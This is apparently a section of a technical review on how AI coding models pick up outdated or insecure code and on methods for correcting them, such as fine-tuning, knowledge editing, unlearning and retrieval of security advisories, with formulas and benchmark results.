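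*Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025) reports that additional training on code checked for security made the code written by a 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 more secure, without reducing the model's ability to write working programs. Training on code that nobody had checked for security improved the programs but could also make them less secure.

A scanner detects general weaknesses, but it doesn't necessarily detect files that were later repaired. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) use the history of public projects to find these files. They take each file in The Stack v2, a public training collection of almost 600 million files, and look for a later version in any project. If the commit message for a change mentions a repair, they treat the older version as faulty. Even the cleaned edition of the collection contained code affected by 6,947 CVEs.

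They propose replacing the old versions with the repaired ones, or at least flagging them as high risk. Each replacement removes an old use and adds a new one. However, they evaluated only the data, not the behaviour of a model trained on it. Flagging the old code may have an advantage over deleting it, because a model that has never seen that code may be worse at recognising and repairing it.

### Stored knowledge and default behaviour

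More exposure can teach a model a new fact without changing the answer it normally gives. The clearest recent evidence involves Vietnam, which reduced its provinces from 63 to 34 and abolished all its districts on 1 July 2025. Hòa Hiệp commune, for example, used to be in Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province, which is now part of Ho Chi Minh City.

In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models which province such places belong to. They asked each question three ways: with no hint, with "as of" and a recent month, and with a mention of the 2025 reform. They counted a model as knowing the reform if it got at least half of the changed places right when the question mentioned the reform.

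Of the 20 models that passed, 14 gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers when the question had no hint. Eight got every changed place right when the question named the reform, and six did so when it gave only the date. The new map was therefore in their weights, but they usually answered from the old one. In the earlier formula, P(known) was high and P(used | known) was low.

Some of these answers were better than the 11% suggests. Claude Fable 5.1 gave only the new province in 2% of its answers but mentioned it in 86%, usually after the old one. The wording of the question also matters, because a question that uses an abolished district in the address could be about the past. When Phan and Nguyen used the new names of communes and wards, Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 mostly put the new province first. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave only the old province for 82% of the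 names that had also existed before the reform, so that model did default to the old map.

The position of the date also mattered. In tests without step-by-step reasoning, 10 of 12 models gave only the old province in at least 68% of answers when the system prompt contained today's date. With reasoning switched on and the date in the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. But hints also led Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 to wrongly put places that had not changed province in a neighbouring one, which lowered their scores on those questions by about 20 percentage points.

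Phan and Nguyen suggest that models default to the old provinces because there is so much older text, and because effective training cutoffs are often earlier than the stated ones, but they didn't examine any training data. This default can shift in newer models. Without a hint, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 gave only the new province in about half of their answers. The other seven Claude models with knowledge of the reform did so in at most 10%.

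### How far this carries over to code

The pattern resembles the PinTrace results, in which most of the CVEs in the chosen library versions were public before the model's cutoff. Code also contains hints about dates. A file full of calls from 2018 may affect a model the way a question beginning "as of 2018" does. Models did write more deprecated calls after outdated lines. In the Vietnamese tests, including "as of January 2025" in the question led 9 of 11 models to give only the old province in at least 88% of answers.

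But a security fix often depends on a detail that the model may not have stored. Several models in the Vietnamese study identified the new province for 68 to 84% of the changed places, but the new commune or ward for at most 4% of those with a new name. An exact version number is a fine detail, like the name of a ward. A model could have stored that Requests had a certificate flaw but not which release fixed it, in which case no hint would produce the right number.

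General hints also help much less with code. Blain and Noiseux told five models to follow security best practice and guard against integer overflow, a weakness in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. Over 50 tasks, the average share of vulnerable programs fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and flaws in memory allocation hardly changed. Naming the reform identifies the fact a model should use, but a model told to guard against integer overflow must still find the line where an overflow can happen.

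The Vietnamese result should therefore carry over best to simple replacements of one known name with another, such as `yaml.load` with `yaml.safe_load`. An old library version can also be the right choice if a project depends on it, whereas an address has only one current province. A direct test would be to ask a coding model for the same program with no hint, with a date, and with the CVE named. Phan and Nguyen leave open whether fine-tuning or knowledge editing can change what a model does by default as well as what it knows.

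## Experiments that change the weights

Fine-tuning and knowledge editing can directly change a model's default answer. A developer picks a situation, such as a program that reads a YAML file, and adjusts the weights until the model writes `yaml.safe_load` there without a reminder. A single edit to a small open model can take only seconds. It is harder to make the change work in programs that look different from the training example, and to keep it from affecting unrelated code.

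### Three ways to change one function

Fine-tuning starts from examples of the desired output. For the YAML flaw, one example could be:

```python
with open(path) as f:
    settings = yaml.     # the model sees the code up to this dot
# text to learn: safe_load(f)
```

The training program looks up the probability p that the model gives to the text to learn and converts it into a loss, L = −log p. The loss is 2.3 when p is 10% and 0.1 when p is 90%. The program then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

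```
θ_new = θ_old − η × ∇L
```

Here θ is the set of all the weights, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to them, and η is the step size. After enough steps, `safe_load` becomes the most likely continuation. But the model uses the same weights for all its other tasks, and nothing in the formula prevents the updates from making it worse at them.

Low-rank adapters restrict the change. The best-known method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of the model's weight matrices:

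```
W_new = W + B × A
```

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. At a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. A model processes its input in successive stages called layers, and a variant called AdaLoRA gives more of these numbers to the layers that matter most for the task.

Locate-then-edit methods try to find where the model stores a fact and rewrite it there. ROME, the best-known of them, first runs tests to find a middle layer that strongly influences the answer. It treats one matrix in that layer as a lookup table. A vector k represents the situation (code that is about to read YAML), and the matrix turns it into an output Wk that leads the model to write `load`. ROME finds a different output, v, that leads to `safe_load`. In simplified form, the smallest change to the matrix that produces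 v is

```
W_new = W + (v − W k) kᵀ / (kᵀ k)
```

Multiplying both sides by k gives W_new k = v, as intended. For any other input x, the output shifts by

```
(v − W k) × (kᵀ x) / (kᵀ k)
```

The shift is zero if x is at right angles to k, and it grows as x becomes more like k. The edit therefore carries over to other YAML code only if the model represents that code similarly, and it also changes unrelated code with a similar representation. ROME's full formula also accounts for which inputs are common, to disturb them less.

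Memory-based methods such as GRACE leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE keeps a table of edits beside the model and replaces one layer's output when the input is close enough to a stored case.

### Four measures of an edit

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, judge an edit on four measures. For the YAML example, they would be:

- **Effectiveness:** the model writes `safe_load` in the example used for the edit.
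- **Generalization:** it still does so after someone renames the variables or rearranges the code without changing its meaning.
- **Portability:** it writes `safe_load` in a different program that needs the same function.
- **Specificity:** it completes unrelated code as it did before.

Portability is the closest of these to unprompted use, because a programmer's file will rarely resemble the example in the edit.

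### Documentation and examples of use

Research on model editing began with facts such as the name of a prime minister. Liu, Pandit and colleagues (2024) extended it to code in *CodeUpdateArena*. They had GPT-4 invent 161 changes to 54 functions in seven Python packages, so that no model could already have been trained on them. One change gives NumPy's `argsort` function an option to sort in reverse. The benchmark has 670 programming tasks that require the changed functions. A solution counts only if it passes every test with the new version of the function and fails at least one with the old version, which confirms that the program relies on the change.

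The researchers then used LoRA to teach three open models one change at a time. They trained one copy on the documentation of the change and another on two solved tasks that used it, mixed with examples of an unrelated change. They checked for damage using part of HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt.

| Model and test | Before | Trained on documentation | Trained on examples |
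|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, changed functions | 4.4 | 4.3 | 22.9 |
| CodeLlama, HumanEval | 39.8 | 28.8 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1, changed functions | 2.9 | 3.1 | 27.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1, HumanEval | 49.3 | 40.0 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1.5, changed functions | 3.2 | 3.6 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1.5, HumanEval | 67.1 | 56.4 | 37.3 |

Training on documentation had almost no effect on the target tasks and lowered each model's HumanEval score by 9 to 11 percentage points. Training on examples worked much better, but two of the three models lost more than 20 points of general ability. The documentation did contain useful information, since the models could make some use of it when it was in their context.

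Some of the gain from examples came from practice with this type of task. On a smaller set of tasks, DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 solved 9.6% after training only on examples of other changes, and 34.8% when the training included the change the task required.

Security advisories are a form of documentation, so if these results carry over, fine-tuning a model on the text of an advisory should do little to improve the code it writes. Repaired programs would be better training material, but very few may exist on the day a weakness is disclosed.

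### Ten methods on deprecated functions

Lin and colleagues tested real deprecations, starting from the 145 pairs of old and new functions that Wang, Huang and colleagues had collected. They searched public projects for code that called the new functions, cut each piece of code off just before the call, and kept it only if the model completed it with the old function three times in a row. This left 82 pairs and between 905 and 1,401 edits per model. The models were small, with 1.3 to 3 billion weights.

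The table gives the results for the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder. The first three columns show how often the completed line contained the new function, and the last shows how often the model called the same function as before in unrelated but similar code. AdaLoRA-L is the researchers' own method. ReplaceAPI is the name-swapping program from Wang, Huang and colleagues' study.

| Method | Effectiveness (%) | Generalization (%) | Portability (%) | Specificity (%) |
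|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 99.3 |
| ROME | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 43.8 |
| GRACE | 97.8 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 99.2 |
| LoRA | 24.0 | 17.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1 | 89.5 | 71.4 | 49.2 |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2 | 90.8 | 74.3 | 88.1 |
| ReplaceAPI | 97.8 | 84.4 | 97.2 | 99.2 |

ROME and the three similar methods in the study got at most 10% of the edited examples right. Lin and colleagues point out that these methods were built for facts with a clear subject, such as "the president of the USA is". The lines before a function call have no such subject, and many different lines can lead to the same call. GRACE reproduced its stored examples but rarely matched reworded versions to them.

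AdaLoRA changed the model's habit in most new programs, but it also altered half of the unrelated completions. AdaLoRA-L reduces that damage by choosing which layers to edit. For each example, it calculates the gradient of the loss on the new function's name alone. The importance of layer i is the average squared gradient over its n editable weights:

```
S_i = (1/n) × Σ (∂L / ∂w_ij)²     for j = 1 to n
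```

Layers that score high for every function probably hold general knowledge, so the method freezes them. It edits the remaining layers with the highest scores for the function in question. Lin and colleagues froze eight of Qwen2.5-Coder's 36 layers and edited eight others. The model's HumanEval score fell from 46.9% to 46.3%, whereas ordinary AdaLoRA lowered it to 36.6%.

Across the three models, AdaLoRA-L produced the right function in 74 to 84% of different programs. The whole line matched the original programmer's in only 10 to 21% of them, although a line can differ and still be correct.

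Lin and colleagues recommend AdaLoRA-L over ReplaceAPI when the arguments of a call matter, because it produced more lines that matched exactly. But it did so only in the edited examples and their rewordings. In different programs, ReplaceAPI matched the whole line slightly more often in all three models, so AdaLoRA-L may have partly memorised the lines in its training examples.

Every function in the tests of Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeGemma was deprecated before the model's training cutoff, as were 70 of the 76 for DeepSeek-Coder. The edits therefore mostly replaced outdated functions the models were already using, and the models may already have been trained on the new ones. For the six functions deprecated after DeepSeek-Coder's cutoff, the edits worked about as well except in different programs, where they did slightly worse, though this comparison includes only 38 edits.

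### Workarounds and accumulated edits

In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's program passes its tests without using the function that an edit to the model was meant to teach. They invented changes to 140 Python functions, such as renaming `tuple` to `create_tuple` or reversing the arguments of `isinstance`, and ran the models' programs in an environment where only the changed versions existed. They tested seven editing methods on three models with about 7 billion weights each.

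After a single edit, models edited with GRACE or a restricted form of fine-tuning solved 63 to 69% of new problems involving the changed function, compared with a baseline of 100% before editing. Many of these solutions avoided the function. On problems where the unedited CodeLlama had used the original function, the copy edited with GRACE solved 41%, 13% with the changed function and 28% without it.

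A workaround may be perfectly good for replacing a deprecated function, but whether it fixes a security flaw depends on what the model writes instead. A model that replaces `yaml.load` with `yaml.unsafe_load` no longer uses the old function, but its code is still unsafe. An evaluation would have to check the finished code for the flaw as well as for the old function.

When Chhetri and colleagues used problems that had no workaround, the edited models solved at most 20% of them with any method, compared with 40 to 80% before editing. Every score in this test is a multiple of 10%, so the test may have had as few as ten problems.

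They also made a series of edits to the same model. The table shows the range across the three models.

| Method | Problems with changed functions solved (%) | Unrelated problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 52 to 58 | 81 to 95 |
| Restricted fine-tuning | 26 to 42 | 33 to 40 |
| ROME, MEMIT, PMET and MALMEN | 0 | 0 |

The last four methods left the models unable to program. One edited model wrote "def" over and over. Each of these methods changes shared weights, so a later edit can undo an earlier one or push the weights further from values that work. GRACE avoided this problem because it stores its edits in a separate table.

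### Edits that target types of weakness

The largest test of editing for security used UltraEdit, a more recent method designed for long series of edits. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 710 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions covering nine CWE types, including SQL injection, path traversal and cross-site scripting. Each edit gave the model the code leading up to a flaw and taught it the next 50 tokens of the repaired version. They applied all 710 edits to the same model.

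UltraEdit calculates its change to the weights directly, without repeated training. The study also tested DINM, which changes the weights that appear most relevant to security, and DEFER*, which stores the edits in an added module. For comparison, it included CoSec, which leaves the main model unchanged. CoSec uses a second, usually smaller model, trained on secure and insecure code, to adjust the probability of each token the main model might write next.

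The researchers tested six models with 3 to 8 billion weights at three levels of randomness and judged security with the scanner CodeQL. The table gives averages calculated from their results. The last column is the share of HumanEval problems solved at the first attempt.

| Method | Secure code, types in the edit (%) | Secure code, types left out (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 70.6 | 55.0 | 43.3 |
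| DINM | 78.1 | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| UltraEdit | 75.0 | 58.5 | 39.3 |
| DEFER* | 70.2 | 53.2 | 37.0 |
| CoSec | 71.2 | 57.5 | 37.5 |

Sun and colleagues summarise the gain on the included types as 15 to 25%. This is relative to each model's original rate, so a rise from 67.7% to 79.2% counts as 17%. The range describes the better results, since only 11 of the 54 combinations of editing method, model and randomness gained 15% or more. The average relative gain was 11.3% for DINM, 6.5% for UltraEdit and 1.5% for CoSec.

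The edits had less effect on the 17 types left out, which included log injection and CWE-502, the type that includes the `yaml.load` flaw. DINM improved all six models, though three by one percentage point or less. UltraEdit improved two models and hardly changed the other four. CoSec did better on the left-out types than on the ones in its training data. A developer therefore can't count on edits for known weaknesses to protect against a new class such as prompt injection.

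DINM caused a large loss of general ability. Sun and colleagues conclude that CoSec preserves a model's ability to write working code better than editing does. This was true when a model got several attempts, but UltraEdit did slightly better on the first attempt. CoSec also made the models 1.4 to 3.2 times slower, while UltraEdit added almost no delay.

The number of examples also mattered. With 50 edits, UltraEdit raised one model's share of secure code from 61.3% to 62.5%. With all 710, the share reached 70.8%. After a new weakness is disclosed, a developer may have only a few repaired programs to work with.

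The security scores don't show whether the code does its job, since a program only has to compile to count. To recover lost ability, Sun and colleagues added a second stage, SafeEdit, which fine-tunes the model on ordinary programming tasks after UltraEdit. Its loss function discourages changes to the weights that UltraEdit edited:

```
L = L_ordinary + μ × ‖θ_edit − θ_edit,saved‖²
```

The second term grows as those weights move away from their values after the edit. On CodeGuard+, a benchmark that tests function and security, the share of programs that were both working and secure rose from 44% to 50%, averaged over eight models. The other half still didn't work, weren't secure, or both. With CoSec, the share that were both working and secure was 37%.

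*GoodVibe* instead fine-tunes only the neurons with the largest gradients when the model labels code as secure or insecure. In C++ and Java, the fine-tuned models wrote up to 2.5 times as much secure code as the originals, with less than 1/4,700 as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning. The method assumes that the parts of a model involved in judging code also influence how it writes code. The gains partly support this assumption, although models often write flaws that they can recognise.

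### Unlearning old code

Unlearning removes unwanted output instead of teaching a replacement. The simplest method reverses fine-tuning by raising the loss on the unwanted code, which makes the model less likely to write it. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, found that this and three other existing methods suppressed about 90% of the targeted code but cut the model's programming ability by more than 60%. Some of the resulting models refused to write code or produced endless line breaks. The test used copyrighted files, which are longer than most security flaws and harder to remove.

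Their own method, PROD, gives the model a new set of probabilities to imitate. Suppose that these are the likely continuations after `yaml.`:

| Next word | Original probability | Target probability |
|---|---|---|
| `load` | 0.70 | 0 |
| `safe_load` | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| `dump` | 0.10 | 0.33 |

PROD sets the unwanted word's probability to zero and divides what it had among the other words in proportion to their own probabilities. It also drops very unlikely words so that they don't become more likely. It then trains the model to match the resulting probabilities. Because these keep most of the original pattern, the model is less likely to lose its general ability.

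The example also shows that unlearning is better suited to removing old coding patterns than to teaching new ones. PROD favours `safe_load` only because the model already gave it a fairly high probability. If a replacement function is newer than the training data, its original probability may be close to zero, and the model will generate something else.

Jiang and colleagues tested PROD on 1,916 examples of insecure code and 3,449 examples of library use. They compared methods by how often each matched or beat the others on both forgetting and general ability. PROD scored 0.70 on insecure code, while the next best method scored 0.25. Its lead on deprecated functions was small, 0.58 to 0.52.

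Neither test closely matches real security work. For the insecure code, the researchers trained the model on flawed examples and then tried to make it forget them, which may be easier than removing a habit it learned from years of public code. Half of the forgetting score depended on how different the new text looked, whether or not it was safe. For the deprecated functions, they split each library's history at a middle version and treated functions from the older half as deprecated, so some may still have been valid.

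### Edits as an emergency channel

The computing time would be short enough for an emergency. An AdaLoRA-L edit took 3.8 seconds on average, after a one-time search for the general layers that took up to about three minutes. UltraEdit made all 710 security edits in less than two minutes. SafeEdit's second stage took much longer, about seven hours for a model with 8 billion weights. None of the studies measured how long people would spend collecting repaired programs, writing tests and checking the edited model.

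A developer with examples and tests ready could release an edit before the first public exploit of a flaw like React2Shell, but the correction in that case was a set of version numbers. The editing experiments changed function names, arguments and coding patterns, so they give no direct evidence that an edit can make a model write the right version number.

An urgent correction can also turn out to be wrong, as the advice to use Requests 2.32.0 did. A developer who keeps the change in a separate adapter can easily undo it by removing the adapter. Undoing it is harder if later edits build on the same weights.

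The need for many edits is a more serious obstacle. A model edited to correct each important flaw could accumulate hundreds of edits in a year. UltraEdit's results are encouraging because most of the six models kept nearly all their general ability after 710 edits. However, DeepSeek-Coder's HumanEval score at the lowest randomness setting fell from 46.7% to 31.1%, and CodeGen's from 18.6% to 10.4%. A developer would have to test each model again after every batch. The models in these experiments had at most 8 billion weights, and larger ones could respond differently.

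The other obstacle is access, because customers of a closed model can't edit its weights. CoSec doesn't change the weights, but it has to adjust probabilities at every token, which an ordinary text interface doesn't allow. An edit to an open model reaches only the people who install the new version.

None of the editing studies reports that a developer has used these methods to correct a security fact in a model already in service, though a developer could have done so without announcing it. The closest documented practice is at Cursor, which makes the coding tool of the same name. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company updates its Composer model from users' reactions. In each round, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens of use, adjusts all the weights, checks the result on internal tests and releases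 it if there is no significant decline.

Cursor doesn't need another company's permission to change its models' weights. Composer 2 and 2.5 build on Kimi K2.5, whose weights can be downloaded, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Cursor's practice shows that a tool company can change a deployed model's weights several times a day. But these changes come from general training rather than edits to a chosen fact, and the training signals include whether users keep the model's code and whether they complain. Code with an unnoticed security flaw can do well on both.

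## Experiments that retrieve current security knowledge

Retrieval leaves the weights alone and supplies security news each time somebody asks for code. For the news to change a program, three things have to go right:

```
P(fact applied) = P(in the store) × P(found | in the store) × P(applied | found)
```

If each of the three steps has a 90% chance of succeeding, a security fact reaches the program 73% of the time. Most experiments have measured all three steps together, using well-known types of weakness. A few have measured only the last step, using changes that the model could not have learned in training.

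### One request, step by step

Gadey, Tohn and colleagues (2026), in *SEEK*, describe a programmer who has started a C program that takes a directory name from the command line. The programmer asks a model to list the directory's contents with the `ls` command. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with downloadable weights, wrote:

```c
snprintf(cmd, sizeof(cmd), "ls %s", dirname);
system(cmd);
```

The `system` function passes the text to a command shell, which treats a semicolon as the start of another command. If the directory name is `docs; rm -r backup`, the program lists `docs` and then deletes `backup`. This weakness is called command injection (CWE-78).

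Gadey and colleagues built SEEK's store in advance from ReposVul, a dataset of CVE records with the code before and after each fix. A program matched the old and new versions of each function by name and dropped pairs with missing information. A language model then condensed each pair into four parts: the coding mistake, the few lines that show it, a general rule for the repair, and the repaired lines. The 964 resulting fixes are attached to a map of 969 CWE types, which links general types to more specific ones.

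When the request arrives, a language model predicts what could go wrong. For the directory program, its prediction might be:

```
type:   CWE-78
cause:  outside input becomes part of a shell command
code:   sprintf(cmd, "ls %s", name); system(cmd);
```

SEEK searches only the fixes attached to CWE-78 and its direct subtypes, or one level further down if those have none. A separate model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The similarity of two vectors a and b is

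```
sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)
```

which is 1 when they point the same way. SEEK compares the predicted code and cause with those of each stored fix and ranks the fixes by

```
score = 0.75 × sim(code) + 0.25 × sim(cause)
```

A fix with similarities of 0.84 and 0.72 would score 0.81. SEEK drops fixes that score below 0.75 and keeps at most four of the rest. The language model then checks whether the prediction and the fixes suit the task, and can trigger one new prediction.

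Finally, SEEK adds the repair rules to the request, along with the repaired lines if they are in the right programming language. A rule might tell the model to pass the name as a separate argument without using a shell:

```c
execlp("ls", "ls", "--", dirname, (char *)NULL);
```

If no fix is suitable, the model receives the original request. On one typical task, the whole process took 22 seconds with one model and 32 with another. The search took less than a quarter of a second.

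### Requests and advisories describe different things

A coding request describes what a program should do, so its wording has little in common with an advisory, which describes what went wrong in another program. For example, a search for the words "list this directory" will tend to find other programs that list directories, whether or not they ever let outside input become part of a shell command.

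One solution is to describe the stored fixes in the same terms as requests. *Give LLMs a Security Course* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called CodeGuarder. For each fix, a language model records what the flawed code was meant to do, the root cause of the flaw, and a pattern for fixing it. The model then splits each incoming request into small steps, such as "allocate memory" and "copy the string", and CodeGuarder searches for fixes to code that did the same thing. It adds the root causes and fixing patterns to the request, with code examples of both.

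To keep the request short, CodeGuarder uses the advice for only the five riskiest steps. It estimates risk from an earlier count of the flaws that language models most often write. A fix for a null pointer error, the most common flaw in that count, has a weight of 0.40, while a fix for any type not in the count has 0.01. A new type of weakness would therefore start at the bottom of the ranking, and CodeGuarder could leave the only warning about it out of a long request.

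RESCUE instead moves the request closer to the language of advisories by searching with the model's draft, the draft's library calls and an explanation of what could go wrong. Shi and Zhang combine the results by rank:

```
score(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of d in search i)
```

A search adds to a weakness type's score only if the type is among the search's ten best results and similar enough to the query. A type that ranks first in one search and third in another scores 1/61 + 1/63, or 0.032, about twice as much as a type that ranks first in one search and gets no score from the other.

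Similarity between pieces of code was the weakest search signal in RESCUE but the strongest in SEEK. This is likely because RESCUE compares a draft with repaired code, while SEEK compares predicted flawed code with real flawed code. If so, a good search query should resemble the flawed code.

Both systems rely on the model's existing knowledge to form the query, so the model can predict a well-known weakness such as command injection but not a class of weakness first described after its training data ended. The Requests flaw would also be hard to find, because no model is likely to predict its CWE type, "always-incorrect control flow", from a request to fetch two web pages.

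A lookup by name would find the Requests advisory. APILOT, a 2024 tool by Bai and colleagues, is an early version of such a lookup. Its list of banned functions can include some that became outdated after the model's training cutoff. But such a list can't help with the directory program, because `system` is a current function that is safe in other programs.

### Results on known weaknesses

The table gives averages over all the models in each study. CodeGuarder was tested on Meta's CyberSecEval, which checks only whether a scanner finds insecure code. The other two systems were tested on CodeGuard+, which also requires the program to work.

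| System | Fixes used for the store | Models | Without the system (%) | With it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGuarder | 12,053 | 4 | 60.8 | 73.1 |
| RESCUE | 704 | 6 | 57.8 | 64.1 |
| SEEK | 964 | 5 | 61.1 | 68.8 |

The 20% gain that Lin, Wang and colleagues report for CodeGuarder is relative to the original rate and equals 12 percentage points. SEEK's best result was with Gemma 4, which rose from 64.7% to 77.4%. Searching all the fixes without the CWE map already brought that model to 73.4%. SEEK's advice also reduced the share of programs that worked by up to six percentage points.

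RESCUE also improved results on CWEval, a benchmark that runs each program against hostile input instead of scanning it. The share of programs that were both working and secure rose by 5 to 13 points for the three models tested, so the gains don't depend on one scanner.

None of the three studies separates its main results by when each flaw became public. The tasks test familiar weaknesses such as SQL injection and buffer overflows. SEEK's fixes come from a dataset that Lin, Wang and colleagues had already used in April 2025, and Gemma 4 came out in 2026, so Gemma 4's training data may well have included most of those flaws. The gains therefore mainly show the effect of supplying familiar information at the right time.

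Another CodeGuarder result supports this reading. Its store had no fixes in C#, JavaScript, PHP or Rust, yet the share of secure code in those languages rose from 55% to 64%. Advice from other languages was evidently enough to make the models more careful.

Gadey and colleagues report that SEEK also works for "unseen" weaknesses, meaning types for which the store had no fix. Across 23 tasks, they found that 85% of programs worked and were secure. The 13 unseen types include log injection and weak cryptography, which are not new to any model. The published totals imply that SEEK scored about 75% on the other 71 tasks, so the 23 were probably easier. There is no score for the same 23 tasks without SEEK, so nobody can tell how much it helped.

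Across five of the models Shi and Zhang tested, RESCUE gained an average of 8.7 points on weakness types in its store and 3.9 points on the rest. A matching entry therefore seems to help more than a general reminder does.

### Following documentation that is newer than the model

In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models apply information newer than their training data. They collected 270 interface changes to Python data libraries such as NumPy and SciPy, all released after December 2023. They then asked 11 models with earlier knowledge cutoffs to write short programs that used the changed functions. Each request described the change, so the results didn't depend on a search.

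The table shows the share of all 2,970 answers, calculated from the published results.

| What the model received | Applied the change at least partly (%) | Applied it and ran (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the change | 78 | 34 |
| The description and the documentation | 92 | 58 |
| Both, with instructions to reason first and check the result | 93 | 67 |

The short description, which resembles a brief security notice, was least effective for deprecated functions. Models used the replacement in only 59% of those answers, even though the description named it, compared with 95% when they had the documentation. Many of the replacements were old enough for the models to know, so the deprecations test new knowledge less well than the other changes do.

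The old habit rarely won outright once the model had the documentation and had checked its work. Only 195 answers ignored the change. In 32 of them the model used just the old interface, and in another 24 it mixed old and new. More often it left the change out. For example, GPT-4o mini was supposed to use NumPy's new function `unique_values`. It called the older `unique` instead and used the new name for a variable:

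```python
unique_values = np.unique(array)
```

A larger group of 781 answers applied the change but failed to run. About 27% of these used the wrong arguments, and 16% assumed that the function did something it doesn't do. Nearly half failed for reasons unrelated to the change. Functions that kept their purpose but changed their name, parameters or return value were the hardest, so models may also struggle with security fixes that change a function's parameters.

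Documentation helped most, followed by a final check in which the model was told to confirm that the old function was gone and that it had invented no arguments. Increasing model size helped less reliably. Larger models used the new information more often, but their programs didn't consistently run better.

All 11 models are old, and the largest open ones have 34 billion parameters. Newer models may do better, since GPT-5.4 made good use of the list of safe versions in the PinTrace tests.

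### Training a model to follow updates

Some of the remaining failures occur because the supplied text conflicts with what the model learned in training. In *ReCode*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model follow the text in these cases. They changed the model's weights to teach it a general skill rather than particular facts.

The exercises came from interface changes listed in the release notes of Python data libraries. GPT-4 wrote pairs of programs that did the same job with the old and new interfaces, and experts checked them. In each of the roughly 2,000 exercises, the model being tested received the old program and a note about the change, and had to write the new program.

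The training method was reinforcement learning. The model made eight attempts at each exercise, a program scored them, and training made the better attempts more likely. The main part of the score was

```
reward = 3.5 × similarity − 1.5     if the syntax is valid
reward = −2                         if it is not
```

where similarity to the correct program runs from 0 to 1. An attempt with a similarity of 0.9 earns 1.65, and one with 0.6 earns 0.6. When the researchers rewarded only exact matches, the gain on the final test shrank from 7.4 points to 1.1. If all eight attempts miss, they all receive the same score, and the model can't learn which was closest.

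The final test was CodeUpdateArena, the set of invented function changes from the fine-tuning experiments. The researchers first removed faulty tasks, and this time they gave every model the documentation in its context. HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, measured general programming ability.

| Model and training | Tasks with changed functions (%) | HumanEval+ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, no extra training | 67.3 | 84.1 |
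| Fine-tuned on the exercises | 69.4 | 70.2 |
| ReCode | 78.7 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 7B, no extra training | 59.1 | 71.3 |
| Fine-tuned on the exercises | 53.4 | 64.0 |
| ReCode | 63.6 | 68.9 |

After ReCode training, the small Qwen model scored slightly higher than a Qwen model with 32 billion weights that had not had this training, which scored 75.7%. The score is the share of programs that pass their tests, so it can include programs that avoid the changed function.

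Unlike knowledge editing, this training doesn't have to be repeated for every new flaw, because a developer could supply information about new flaws in the model's context. But the experts had checked every update in the exercises, so the model had no practice in rejecting a false one.

### Patched code without an explanation

*SoK: Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases* (December 2025) seems to contradict the gains from retrieval. Wu, Li and colleagues showed six models either the flawed or the patched version of 200 real C and C++ functions and asked for new code with the same instructions. The models reproduced vulnerabilities at a similar rate in both cases, around 45%. The flawed version raised the rate by only 1.0 to 5.5%, which was not statistically significant.

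The experiment compared patched code with flawed code, so it can't show whether patched code is better than no example. It was also too small to detect gains as small as those of RESCUE and SEEK. With two groups of 200 and a rate near 45%, a difference has to be about ten percentage points to be statistically significant, and those systems gained an average of six and eight points.

The form of the example probably matters too. A model can't tell from a patched function alone which line changed or why. Shi and Zhang tested this by giving three models the raw fixes from their store, without the guidelines and without trimming the code to the relevant lines. The table shows the percentage of programs that were both working and secure.

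| Model | No advice | Raw fixes | RESCUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 59.7 | 55.6 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 51.2 | 53.9 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.7 | 45.3 | 56.2 |

Raw fixes made two of the three models worse. The average example was about 90 lines long, and more than 80% of it had nothing to do with the flaw. In the `yaml.load` example, the repair changes one line of a function that mostly reads from and writes to a database. A model that imitates the whole function can easily miss that line. The findings are therefore compatible, since a short explanation with the relevant lines helps even though patched code alone does little.

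### From months to hours

The delay for a retrieval system has three main parts:

```
delay = time from public fix to advisory
      + time from advisory to database entry
      + half the interval between updates of the store
```

The NVD entry for the Requests flaw followed the CVE record within an hour, and a store that updates every night adds half a day on average. The news could therefore have reached a model about half a day after the advisory, compared with several months through training data. That would still have been ten weeks after the public fix, because a store of advisories can't include a flaw before somebody writes one.

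The interval between updates matters most when attackers are quick. The first working exploit for React2Shell appeared about 30 hours after disclosure. If the database entry appeared on the day of disclosure, a store updated daily would have had it before the exploit. The chance would have been only 18% for a store updated weekly (30 of 168 hours).

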